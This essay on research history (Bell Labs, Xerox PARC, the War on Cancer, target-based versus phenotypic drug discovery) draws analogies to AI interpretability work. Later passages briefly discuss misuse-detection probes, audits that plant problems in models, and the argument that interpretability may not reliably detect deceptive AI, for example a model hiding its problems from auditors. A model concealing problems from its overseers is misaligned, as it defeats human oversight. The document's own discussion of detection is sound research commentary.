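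Bell limited how far researchers could pursue their discoveries. In the early 1930s, Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from the Milky Way while investigating static on radio telephone links. His discovery founded radio astronomy, but Bell later asked him to work on something else. Managers also discouraged researchers from developing a device beyond a simple working model, so that product work wouldn't crowd out science. They set up a separate development group for the transistor early in 1948, and by 1950 it had more people than the research side. The physicists had worked without pressure for practical results for only about two years before the first transistor, though they were building on more than a decade of semiconductor research at Bell and elsewhere.

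Much of the laboratory's work also had no use within the company. Federal investigators reported in the 1930s that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. Some of the unused patents may have helped keep competitors out. But a company with steady income and a wide range of products could afford research that produced nothing useful, and it had a better chance than most of finding a use for an unexpected result.

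### The 1956 decree

The US government sued AT&T in 1949, accusing it of monopolizing telephone equipment and asking the court to separate it from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell's research, lobbied against a breakup. In the 1956 settlement, Bell agreed to stay out of every industry except telecommunications and to license all its existing patents without royalties. These 7,820 patents were about 1.3% of all American patents then in force, and more than half of them applied mainly outside telecommunications.

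*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared these patents with similar ones that Bell did not own. Over the first five years, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group, or about 1,000 extra citations. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those by large, older companies by about 6%. The paper also found that the total number of patents grew faster in the affected fields than in similar ones.

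They found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the government had wanted to open up. Competitors could use Bell's designs, but AT&T's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The published version of the study (2020) also reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

The transistor spread earlier than most of Bell's other inventions. Bell began licensing it widely in 1952, while the lawsuit was pending, for an advance of $25,000, and within a year manufacturers were selling hearing aids that used it. Watzinger and colleagues note that transistor patents do not account for their main result.

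Because the decree kept Bell out of other industries, the company also moved its research towards telecommunications. The public gained from Bell's existing discoveries, but Bell had less reason to make new ones outside its own business.

### What PARC invented

Xerox, which made most of its money from office copiers, opened PARC in California in 1970. Its chairman had said the company would develop "the architecture of information", and the researchers were largely free to decide what that meant. They formed their own groups, and a project went ahead if its originator could persuade enough colleagues to join. They also agreed to build every system so that 100 people could use it (*Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future*, IEEE Spectrum, 1985).

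In November 1972 two engineers began building the Alto, a personal computer whose software could control every dot on the screen. The first was running by April 1973, and about 200 were in use by 1976. PARC's researchers connected their Altos with a new kind of network, Ethernet. Each machine waited until the cable was free, then sent its message with the recipient's address attached. If two machines' messages collided, each machine waited a random time before trying again.

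The Alto displayed overlapping windows, and its users pointed at things with a mouse, which Douglas Engelbart had invented at another laboratory in the 1960s. Larry Tesler, a PARC researcher, thought the mouse was a bad idea and set out to prove it. He had people who had never used a computer edit text with cursor keys for an hour, and then gave them a mouse. He recalled that after two minutes they never touched the cursor keys again. Tesler learned in an afternoon that he was wrong, and Nanda's team wants proxy tasks to give researchers that kind of feedback.

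The laser printer came from an engineer whom Xerox had discouraged. In the late 1960s, at the company's laboratory in New York State, Gary Starkweather proposed using a laser to draw an image on a copier's light-sensitive drum. His boss told him it was a terrible idea, according to Hagerty (2020) in *Gary Starkweather Invented a Laser Printer at Xerox*. Starkweather moved to PARC in 1971 and continued the work there. The faces of the spinning mirror that moved the beam were slightly out of line, so the printed lines were unevenly spaced. He corrected this with a $10 lens instead of a $15,000 mirror, according to Sproull and Whitted in *Gary K. Starkweather*.

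PARC had failures too. One group spent years dividing office work among a cluster of 12 small computers, and its system became redundant once the Alto caught on. Another tried to build a machine that could read printed pages and send them by fax, but gave up in 1975 because the machine would have needed tens of thousands of chips.

### What Xerox earned and what it missed

Xerox made money from PARC's research through the laser printer. It started selling the 9700 in 1977 for $295,000, and the printer eventually brought in more than $1 billion a year. IEEE Spectrum reported that profits from laser printing had repaid the cost of PARC's first decade with interest. These profits are missing from the familiar story, in which Xerox's managers ignored PARC's work until Steve Jobs visited in 1979, took the ideas back to Apple and turned them into the Macintosh.

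Even so, Xerox was slow to sell laser printers. In 1972 it refused to bid on a government laboratory's order for five of them, because it might have lost $150,000 on repairs. IBM installed its first laser printer in 1976, a year before Xerox's product came out, and Canon later sold much cheaper ones.

The Apple part of the story also has problems. Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit* points out that Apple had already started both the Lisa and the Macintosh, its computers with graphical displays, when Jobs visited PARC. PARC's researchers also published widely, and about 2,000 visitors saw the Alto in 1975 alone. Jobs got a more detailed demonstration because he had let Xerox buy 100,000 Apple shares for $1.05 million. Bill Atkinson, an Apple programmer, told Hiltzik (2011), in *The truth about Steve Jobs and Xerox PARC*, that he did not copy PARC's display, but that seeing that someone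 had solved the problems he was stuck on gave him the confidence to find his own solution. According to the museum Living Computers, Xerox sold the shares for about $1.2 million before Apple went public in 1980, so it made little from what could have been the most valuable part of the deal.

Xerox did mishandle the personal computer. In August 1976 it turned down PARC's proposal to mass-produce the Alto. Until that year it had no organization for turning PARC's prototypes into products, while Bell had created one for the transistor within months. Xerox launched an office computer, the Star, in 1981. It sold poorly, partly because a full installation could cost $250,000 (Hiltzik, *Inside the 1979 Silicon Valley demo that made Apple what it is today*). But Apple's Lisa failed too, so recognizing a good idea was not enough. Apple's engineers had to do original work to make such a computer reliable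 and cheap. PARC's mice broke so often that the repair room kept the good ones in a shoebox and the bad ones in a 50-gallon drum. In 1984 the Macintosh cost about $2,500.

Other inventions reached the market through people who left Xerox. Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, founded the networking company 3Com, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe. Chesbrough (*Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*, 2002) counted 35 technology-based organizations that came out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. He found that Xerox had managed many of these departures deliberately, though it gave up much of their potential value. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) add that Xerox judged new ventures by how well they fitted the way it already made money, while the successful ones made money in different ways. Xerox understood how to profit from machines that print on paper,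 which helps explain why the laser printer was its great success.

### Large companies do less science

The government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984. Bell Labs passed to the equipment maker Lucent in 1996, and its later owner, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics research in 2008. Other large companies were also moving away from science.

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied large companies between 1980 and 2006. They counted scientific articles by company researchers and estimated how much research and patents each contributed to a company's value. Publications fell in a range of industries. Over the same period, research came to add less to a company's value, while patents continued to add about as much as before.

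Arora and colleagues think it is unlikely that the decline happened mainly because companies were doing just as much research but keeping more of it secret. They also did not find that science had become less useful for invention. In an earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose* (2015), they link the decline to globalization and to companies specializing in fewer products. The second factor fits Nelson's 1962 argument that nobody can predict where basic research will lead, so a company that makes only a few things is less likely to be able to use the results.

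In later work, Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer (2021) found that companies do more research when their own inventions build on it, and less when their rivals' inventions do. Companies can also buy technology from start-ups or license it from universities, so part of the decline in corporate research may be a sensible division of labour. It would still be a loss if universities did not take up the work that companies drop, such as research that needs expensive equipment or close contact with a product.

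Artificial intelligence has been an exception, because companies have published much of its most influential research. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which it released in 2022, before Google had a comparable product. Apple had overtaken Xerox in much the same way. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had become slower to publish research that might help its competitors.

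### Interpretability teams inside companies

The main advantage of a company team is access to the model, which Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on. A university group that can only send prompts to the finished product could not have done that audit, just as a physicist without Bell's metallurgists would have struggled to get good enough crystals. Goodfire does not train its own frontier language models, so it depends on open models and its partners. For example, it has studied Evo 2, a model of DNA, with the Arc Institute, the non-profit laboratory that led the model's development.

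Company teams are also close to practical problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reported that probes for detecting misuse often failed when moved from short inputs to long ones. A team that tested its probes only on short examples might never have found this. Goodfire gets problems from its customers, and Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic gets them from safety staff and real incidents.

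Bell's managers worried that such problems would take up all of their researchers' time, so they gave proven devices to a separate group. An interpretability team that helps audit every new model could easily end up doing mostly development, especially when a new model appears every few months. A company could give steering and probes to a separate group once they work reliably, and leave the original researchers free to find out why these methods work.

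The companies publish many of their methods but share much less of what outsiders would need to check those methods on the best models. In 2024 OpenAI described a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that it had trained on GPT-4, but the autoencoders it released were for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The same year, Anthropic published examples of the features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet but did not release the model. Google DeepMind made both its Gemma Scope autoencoders and the Gemma models they were trained on freely available, so outsiders can repeat and extend that work. Goodfire has released autoencoders for Meta's Llama models.

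The results of the 1956 decree suggest that free access to methods can help small groups a great deal, but helps less where one company controls something else they need. In telecommunications that was the network, and in interpretability it is the activations of the most capable models. The comparison isn't exact, because a telephone was useless if Bell wouldn't connect it, whereas a finding from an open model may also hold for a closed one.

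None of the three AI developers is protected from competition as Bell was. They can pay for research from product revenue or investors' money, but both sources depend on staying ahead of rivals. Goodfire also has investors who will eventually expect a return. Anthropic pursued full reverse engineering for about four years after its founding in 2021 before changing priorities. That is twice as long as Bell's physicists took to make a transistor after their group was formed, but less than half as long as Starkweather's printer took to go from idea to product.

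A company can withdraw promised support even sooner. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work for four years on controlling AI much smarter than people, with interpretability as part of its plan. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but dissolved the team after ten months. Leo Gao and others continued interpretability research at OpenAI. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, moved to Anthropic within weeks to continue his work, as Tesler had moved from PARC to Apple.

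## The War on Cancer and missions launched before the science was ready

Like OpenAI's superalignment team, the American campaign against cancer had a deadline. In 1970 both houses of Congress voted unanimously for a resolution to conquer the disease by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. No cure came, but the campaign paid for research that changed how scientists explain cancer. Interpretability now has a target date too. In April 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted it to detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

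### A cure for the bicentennial

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s, led the campaign. On 9 December 1969 her committee ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the moon.

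A Senate panel, which Lasker had largely chosen, then proposed a separate cancer agency and a budget of $800 million to $1 billion by 1976. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the moon. In *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the campaign, Rettig (1977) found that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) or the scientific community had publicly called the 1976 date preposterous.

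Scientists did object to the separate agency, and their reasons also gave grounds to doubt the date. At Senate hearings in March 1971, John Cooper, who spoke for the medical colleges, testified that cancer researchers lacked the kind of understanding that had preceded the atomic bomb and the space programme. A senator asked Robert Marston, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whether an effort on the scale of the moon programme would have conquered cancer if it had begun ten years earlier. Marston answered "absolutely no", because the money would have gone to the wrong areas. Both men had interests to protect, since the NIH stood to lose its cancer institute and Cooper's colleges, as Senator Edward Kennedy pointed out, depended on NIH grants.

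The most famous objection came from Sol Spiegelman of Columbia University, who compared an attempt to cure cancer at that time to a moon landing by people who did not know "Newton's laws of motion". Later writers often change this to "laws of gravity", but Time printed the wording about motion in *The Politics of Cancer* in mid-1971. By the end of that year Spiegelman held an $800,000 contract from the NCI's virus programme, so he was not against spending the money.

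Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. The act kept the NCI inside the NIH, but let the president appoint the NCI's director and let the institute send its budget request straight to the White House. According to Rettig, the NCI's funds rose from $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977, about 2.3 times as much after inflation. About 250 scientists helped write a national cancer plan whose supporting documents filled seven volumes. The plan helped the institute explain itself to Congress, but managers rarely used it to run their programmes.

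### A vaccine against an unknown virus

The most ambitious part of the effort began before the Act, in 1964, when the NCI started what was later called the Special Virus Cancer Program to find viruses that cause human cancer and make vaccines against them. Scientists already knew that some viruses caused tumours in animals, and they had found a virus in an African lymphoma that they suspected of causing the disease.

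Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT, looked for a discovery that had persuaded scientists to invest so much in human cancer viruses, but he could not find one. He told the Cancer History Project that the effort was like building a rocket for a planet whose existence was still in dispute. The programme's leaders justified it by its urgency. Carl Baker, who became the institute's director, would count off at meetings how many people had died of cancer in the past few minutes. He thought the country could not wait for scientists to agree that a virus existed when so many people were dying. The planners therefore prepared for every stage at once, from discovery to mass production of a vaccine.

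The journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Special Virus Cancer Program* (*Science*, December 1971) that the programme's budget had grown from $10 million to $49 million a year. Most NIH money went out as grants, which independent scientists reviewed, but this programme used contracts, and its own officials largely decided who got them. Robert Huebner, one of three branch chiefs, had a review panel of nine. Six of its members held contracts from the programme, and two more worked for the NCI.

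In 1971 three of the programme's laboratories each announced a probable human cancer virus. Rival laboratories in the programme soon concluded that one was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells. Another, found after researchers grew human tumour cells in cats, turned out to be a cat virus. The third did not prove to be a human cancer virus either. Competing scientists could expose this kind of error within months, but the review panels had little power to question the assumption behind the programme.

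An outside committee led by the biologist Norman Zinder questioned the NCI's cancer virus programme in 1974. Its members accepted that viruses were worth studying, but thought too little was known about how they might cause human cancer to aim for a vaccine. They were also sure that the same money would have achieved much more if more laboratories had competed openly for it. The NCI tightened its reviews and closed the programme in 1978. By then it had spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars on cancer viruses, according to MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*.

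### A cancer gene in healthy cells

The most important result came from a chicken tumour virus that Peyton Rous had described in 1911. By the early 1970s researchers had mutants of the virus that could infect cells but not turn them cancerous. The mutants were missing one gene, *src*.

Stehelin, Varmus, Bishop and colleagues (1976), in *DNA related to the transforming gene(s) of avian sarcoma viruses*, used the mutants to find out where *src* came from. They made radioactive DNA copies of the normal virus's genes and removed every piece that matched a mutant's, leaving only copies of *src*. Matching strands of DNA stick together, so they mixed these copies with DNA from healthy birds to look for a match. The copies stuck to chicken DNA, and less tightly to DNA from more distantly related birds such as the emu. Birds had therefore carried a version of the gene since before these species separated,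 and the virus had picked it up from a cell. This suggested that cancer could begin without a virus, when something damaged or disrupted one of a cell's own genes.

Huebner and his colleague George Todaro had predicted that healthy cells would contain a cancer gene, or oncogene, but they thought an ancient virus had put it there. Researchers could use their theory to work out roughly where to look, but it was wrong about what they would find. Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* that the programme's work led directly to the theory that replaced the programme's own assumption.

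The history of reverse transcriptase shows how hard it is to divide the credit. Researchers needed this enzyme to copy the virus's genes into DNA, and Howard Temin and David Baltimore had discovered it independently in 1970. Wade reported that neither had money from the programme at the time, although it had supplied Baltimore with virus. The programme then gave other scientists $4.5 million worth of virus to study the enzyme. Progress also depended on people outside cancer research. A scientist interviewed by Annenberg Learner recalled that nobody could isolate a particular human gene until gene cloning made it possible in about 1977.

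The *src* gene turned out to make a tyrosine kinase, an enzyme that changes how other proteins behave by attaching phosphate to them. A mouse leukaemia virus carried *abl*, a gene for a similar enzyme. Researchers found the human version of *abl* at a break in an abnormal chromosome that doctors had first seen in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia in 1960. The break joins *abl* to another gene and leaves the enzyme permanently switched on. Imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks that enzyme. In the main trial, 89% of the patients who started on the drug were alive five years later.

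Imatinib came 25 years after the *src* experiment and 30 years after the Act. It owes a good deal to the research on chromosomes, which had nothing to do with viruses. But Vogt (2026), in *Cancer Genes*, notes that retrovirus research defined several oncogenes that became the basis of successful targeted drugs. (A retrovirus is a virus that uses reverse transcriptase to copy itself into a cell's DNA.) In the early 1980s, the same research helped scientists identify HIV, also a retrovirus, as the cause of AIDS.

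### What happened to the death rate

In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith published an assessment of progress against cancer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that the age-adjusted death rate, which removes the effect of an ageing population, had risen between 1950 and 1982. They concluded that the country was "losing the war against cancer" and should put more effort into prevention. Lung cancer accounted for the rise in the death rate, while the combined rate for all other cancers had been falling slowly.

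The overall cancer death rate peaked in 1991 at about 215 per 100,000 people and had fallen 34% by 2023, to about 142. Some sceptics missed this decline because of the years they compared. New Statesman (2013) gave rates of 193 for 1950 and 186 for 2004, and concluded that 54 years of research had saved seven lives per 100,000. Between those years, the rate had risen by about 22 and then fallen by about 29.

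Katrina Goddard and colleagues at the NCI estimated in 2024 that advances in prevention, screening and treatment averted 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. They compared actual deaths with models of what would have happened without those advances. They attributed about 57% of the averted deaths to reduced smoking, about 23% to screening and about 20% to treatment. Treatment's share across all cancers is probably higher, because the five do not include leukaemia or the main childhood cancers, where treatment has made more difference.

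The largest saving thus came from knowledge that predated the Act. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, without knowing how smoke damages a cell, and the Surgeon General warned the public in 1964, the year the virus programme began. An essay on the history site Bunk points out that work on vaccines took time away from studying the environmental and behavioural causes of cancer.

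### Did the mission pay for the missing science?

The mission failed to deliver what it promised. Its defenders reply that the promise raised money for the basic research that scientists needed. Benno Schmidt, who chaired the Senate panel, recalled in 1995 that he had known this research had to come first, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*. Frank Rauscher, who directed the NCI from 1972 to 1976, said in a statement collected by the Cancer History Project that oncogenes might be among the programme's most important legacies. The Cancer Letter's *Virus Cancer Program Includes "Some of the Best Basic Research Anywhere"* reported in January 1976, before the *src* result, that the virus programme's head was already defending it as home to "some of the best basic research anywhere".

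These men were defending their own work, and two of them were looking back after the discoveries. Also, successful missions leave visible results, but nobody can list the discoveries that scientists would have made with the same money elsewhere, as the economist Nicolai Foss points out in *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*.

Scheffler thinks that without the programme, scientists would have taken much longer to connect retroviruses with the genetics of cancer. Individual grants were also unlikely to have paid for large supplies of purified virus, and even some of the critics among Wade's sources approved of that kind of spending. The goal of a vaccine is harder to defend, because it encouraged officials to fund a search for human viruses when, as the Zinder committee saw, they did not understand cancer well enough to plan one. The programme did pay for some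 of the missing science, but probably in spite of its plan and timetable.

### What the bomb and the moon landing had that cancer lacked

Nixon compared the cancer effort to two projects whose basic physics was known at the start. German chemists split uranium in 1938, and within months physicists knew that each split, or fission, releases more than one neutron, and that these neutrons can split more atoms. If each fission causes two more, about 80 rounds of doubling will split a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. So when the Manhattan Project began in 1942, its scientists knew that a bomb was possible in principle and what they still had to measure. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from their reactors would start to react too early in one of their designs and the bomb would fizzle, so they changed the design before building it.

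The engineers of the Apollo programme could calculate even more in advance. A rocket's gain in speed depends on the speed of its exhaust, *v*, and on its mass before and after it burns its fuel:

gain in speed = *v* ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket with exhaust at 4.2 km per second must start out about 14 times as heavy as it ends up to reach 11.2 km per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth. Gravity and air resistance make the real requirement higher. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, engineers could use calculations like this to see how far their rockets fell short.

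Apollo's engineers still had to solve problems that theory did not cover. Violent pressure waves in the burning fuel could destroy the Saturn V's main engines, and nobody could reliably predict them. The engineers set off small bombs inside running engines, altered the plate that sprayed in the fuel, and repeated this until the waves died out quickly. They could see within seconds whether a change had worked. Cancer researchers in 1971 had no equation for what a cure required, and a trial of a new treatment took years. They could not test a suspected virus directly either, since that would have meant trying to give people cancer.

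This suggests that planners should set a deadline only when they can calculate whether a proposed route can reach the goal, or can test it quickly enough to change course before the deadline. Until then, more money may speed up research, but nobody has grounds for promising a date.

### Critics and defenders of missions

Polio is consistent with this rule. A charity, the March of Dimes, pushed for a vaccine and got one in 1955, much sooner than most experts had predicted, and NCI officials often cited this success. But researchers had known since 1908 that a virus causes polio, they already had vaccines against other viruses, and from 1949 they could grow the polio virus in ordinary tissue. They knew much less about how the virus causes paralysis, which suggests that the science can be ready for a mission before researchers fully understand the mechanism.

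According to Scheffler, two Nobel laureates argued at an NCI meeting in 1978 about whether to develop a vaccine against hepatitis B. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the virus, wanted one because the virus seemed to cause liver cancer. Baltimore objected that nobody understood how it might do so. Blumberg answered that people develop vaccines without such knowledge all the time. Baltimore then said that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer at home. Blumberg was right about the vaccine. Taiwan began giving it to babies in 1984, and within about ten years the rate of liver cancer among children had roughly halved. So one of the most effective measures against cancer was already feasible, but it did not count as a success for the mission.

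Foss would go further than the readiness rule. He argues that the knowledge needed to direct discovery does not exist until someone has made the discovery. His argument is persuasive for the search for human cancer viruses, but polio is evidence against it as a general claim, because the March of Dimes knew enough to choose a useful problem.

The best-known defender of missions is the economist Mariana Mazzucato, whose book *Mission Economy* Foss attacks. She wants governments to set a clear goal and let many groups try different ways of reaching it. The virus programme fails by that standard too, because it settled on a type of cause and a type of remedy before it began. The NCI has also done better with a more specific goal. In *A Cutting-Edge Bureaucracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the sociologist Natalie Aviles credits the institute's mission and culture with supporting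 pioneering work on the vaccine against human papillomavirus. Others had already shown that this virus causes cervical cancer by the time NCI scientists developed the basis for the vaccine in the early 1990s.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though he did not predict that it would. In the same essay, he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two descriptions are very similar, so the company's target seems to fall at least two years before its chief executive expected the science to be ready.

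He wanted to hurry because AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Baker argued similarly from the number of cancer deaths. Urgency is a good reason to spend more on a problem, but it is not evidence of how long the problem will take to solve.

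Neel Nanda replied in a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He did not expect interpretability, or any other current approach, to become highly reliable on its own, partly because researchers who find no sign of deception cannot tell whether they have missed it. He recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Anthropic changed its priorities in December 2026, but the short-term safety work it now favours suits a target for detection better than one for full understanding, so the change does not mean that it has abandoned the target.

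Interpretability meets part of the readiness rule more easily than cancer research did in 1971. Researchers can observe everything inside a model and run an experiment in hours. They can also test their methods on planted problems, and Amodei reported that several teams had found a planted problem, some with the help of interpretability tools. But researchers can't tell whether a method detects "most" problems without knowing how many there are, and his essay did not define a test. If auditors found 18 of 20 planted problems, the true detection rate for problems of that kind could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. The rate might be much lower for problems that arise on their own in training, especially if a model is hiding them.

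Amodei also proposed a way to gain time, an option the cancer campaigners did not have. He argued that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead over China in AI, and that they could use part of that lead to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems.

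## Finding drugs with and without a known mechanism

In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they think causes a disease, and then look for a compound that acts on it. The textbook example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that grew out of research on cancer genes. In phenotypic screening, researchers test many compounds on cells or animals and keep those that have the desired effect, whether or not anyone knows why they work. Paul Ehrlich's laboratory found the syphilis drug Salvarsan this way, by testing about 900 compounds on infected rabbits, according to *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans*.

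Most drug companies switched in the 1980s from testing compounds for their effects to looking for compounds that act on a chosen protein target, because gene cloning let them make and study one protein at a time. Their record is therefore about as close as history comes to a direct comparison between research that starts from a mechanism and research that starts from a result.

### One drug found each way

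By 1985 researchers suspected that the permanently active enzyme in chronic myeloid leukaemia was driving the disease. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy tried to block enzymes of that type. They started with a compound that acted on a different enzyme, changed it a piece at a time, and tested each version on purified enzymes. One small addition removed the unwanted activity, and another made the compound dissolve well enough to work as a pill. In 1996 the company's scientists and Brian Druker, an oncologist in Oregon, reported that the compound cut the growth of leukaemia colonies from patients' cells by more than 90% without reducing the growth of normal colonies. Trials in patients began in 1998.

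In this case researchers knew from theory exactly what to look for. But imatinib also blocks at least two other enzymes they had not planned to target, which probably helps it work against several other cancers (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022, *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*).

Daclatasvir, a drug for hepatitis C, came from a phenotypic screen. For years nobody could grow the virus in the laboratory. In 1999 researchers in Germany made a piece of its genetic material that copies itself inside human liver cells without producing infectious virus. Scientists at Bristol-Myers Squibb then tested a large collection of compounds on such cells, looking for any that slowed the copying without harming the cells. To find out what the best compounds acted on, they grew the cells with the drug until resistant copies appeared, then checked which viral gene had changed. It was the gene for a protein called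 NS5A. A target-based project would probably have passed over NS5A, because it had no known enzyme activity to measure in a test tube.

In an early trial, a single dose of daclatasvir cut the amount of virus in patients' blood about 2,000-fold within a day. Combinations that include drugs of this type now clear the virus in more than 90% of patients. Even after identifying the drug's target, NS5A, the team couldn't explain why the drug was so strong. It works with less than one molecule of drug for every 1,000 molecules of NS5A. Vincent and colleagues use this to argue that identifying a target is different from understanding a mechanism. Similarly, finding the component of a neural network that affects some behaviour is different from understanding how it does so.

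Researchers can also be wrong about a drug's target and still have a compound that works in the laboratory. Several studies had suggested that some breast cancers need a protein called MELK, and companies were already testing a drug against it. The New York Times (2019) reported that when Jason Sheltzer and his colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory deleted the MELK gene, the cancer cells kept growing, and the drug still killed them. They repeated the experiment with other cancer drugs in clinical trials and got the same result. The drugs were killing cells in some way that their developers had not intended. Nobody would have learned this from the drugs' effects alone, because the drugs killed cancer cells as expected.

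### Three counts that disagree

Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, examined the 259 new drugs that American regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. They focused on the 75 that were first in class (the first to work in a particular way). Of these, 25 were biologics (large molecules such as antibodies) and 50 were small molecules. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of the small molecules and target-based discovery produced 17, even though the industry had put most of its effort into the target-based approach. The other five came from modifying natural substances.

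The balance varied by disease. Among small molecules for the brain and nervous system, phenotypic methods led 7 to 1, while for cancer they trailed 3 to 5, as one would expect if targets help most where researchers already understand the disease. Target-based methods also produced more follower drugs, which work in the same way as an existing drug. Swinney and Anthony counted 83 of these, compared with 30 from phenotypic screening.

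Three scientists at the drug company Novartis repeated the exercise in 2014 and reached the opposite conclusion. They counted 113 first-in-class drugs from 1999 to 2013. They classed 78 as target-based and 33 as not, and put two in neither group. They treated biologics as target-based, since researchers usually design an antibody to act on a particular protein. They also defined phenotypic screening more narrowly, which left 8 drugs in that category. The other 25 of the 33 came from following up a compound whose effects people already knew, such as the active ingredient of a traditional remedy.

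These definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Even without the biologics, and with every small molecule found without a target counted as phenotypic, the Novartis list has 45 target-based drugs and 32 phenotypic ones. The rest must come from the five extra years and decisions about individual drugs. For example, the antibiotic linezolid and the schizophrenia drug aripiprazole are on Swinney and Anthony's list of first-in-class drugs but not on the Novartis list.

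The extra years matter because drugs take so long to develop. In the Novartis data, the median time from the first publication of the idea to approval was 20 years for target-based drugs and 25 years for the others. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985, when few companies could have used a target-based method. Swinney and Anthony had looked for such a delay and found little sign of one, but their data covered only ten years of approvals, a short period for detecting it.

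In *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, Sadri (2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and concluded that target-based tests had produced only 9.4% of all small-molecule drugs. The share is low partly because it includes drugs from before anyone could isolate a target. *Types is Types* (2023), a blog post about the review, puts the total at 1,144 drugs, which would mean a little over 100 were target-based. Swinney and Anthony counted 100 target-based small molecules in just ten years of approvals, so Sadri must define "target-based" much more strictly. The review also argues that even those few drugs work partly through effects on other molecules, which researchers unknowingly selected for when they tested the compounds on animals and people.

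None of the three studies counted failures, so we can't calculate success rates from them. If companies had run 1,000 target-based projects and 200 phenotypic ones to get Swinney and Anthony's 17 and 28 drugs, the success rates would be 1.7% and 14%. With 500 target-based projects and 1,500 phenotypic ones, they would be 3.4% and 1.9%. Nobody has published the real numbers. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives an average success rate of 4.9% from the first toxicity test to approval, but does not divide it by approach. The counts are good evidence that both approaches can find important drugs, but they don't help a company much in choosing between them.

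### A better test or a bigger search

Comparing good tests with bad ones may be more useful. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked why drug research had become so expensive while its tools improved so much. By the 1990s a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year as before, and the cost of screening them against proteins later fell tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

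Their explanation depends on predictive validity, which is how well a test's ranking agrees with the outcome that matters. For a drug, the test might measure how tightly a compound binds to a protein, and the outcome might be whether the compound helps patients. Scannell and Bosley measure predictive validity as the correlation, ρ, between the two.

A small example shows how their model works. Suppose that test scores and the true quality of compounds both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that only the best 1% of compounds, those with a quality above 2.326, would make good drugs. Compounds with a score of *y* then have an average quality of ρ*y*, and their qualities vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The chance that one of them is a good drug is

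Φ((ρ*y* − 2.326) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve up to a point. A company that can test 1,000 compounds can insist on a score that only one in 1,000 reaches, which is about 3.09. If ρ is 0.2, compounds with that score have an average quality of only 0.62, and about 4% of them are good drugs. Testing more compounds lets the company demand a higher score.

| Correlation between test and outcome | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
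|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.1% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.3 | 7.1% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 45% | 61% |

With the worst test, testing a hundred times as many compounds raises the chance of success from 4.1% to 6.6%. Improving the test's correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 raises it to 7.1% without testing any more compounds. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they studied. They remark that many drug researchers would consider a change of 0.1 in the correlation too small to notice. A bigger search helps much more when the test is good, as the bottom row shows. In another of their calculations, one test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 compounds to find a good one, while three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, needed 70.

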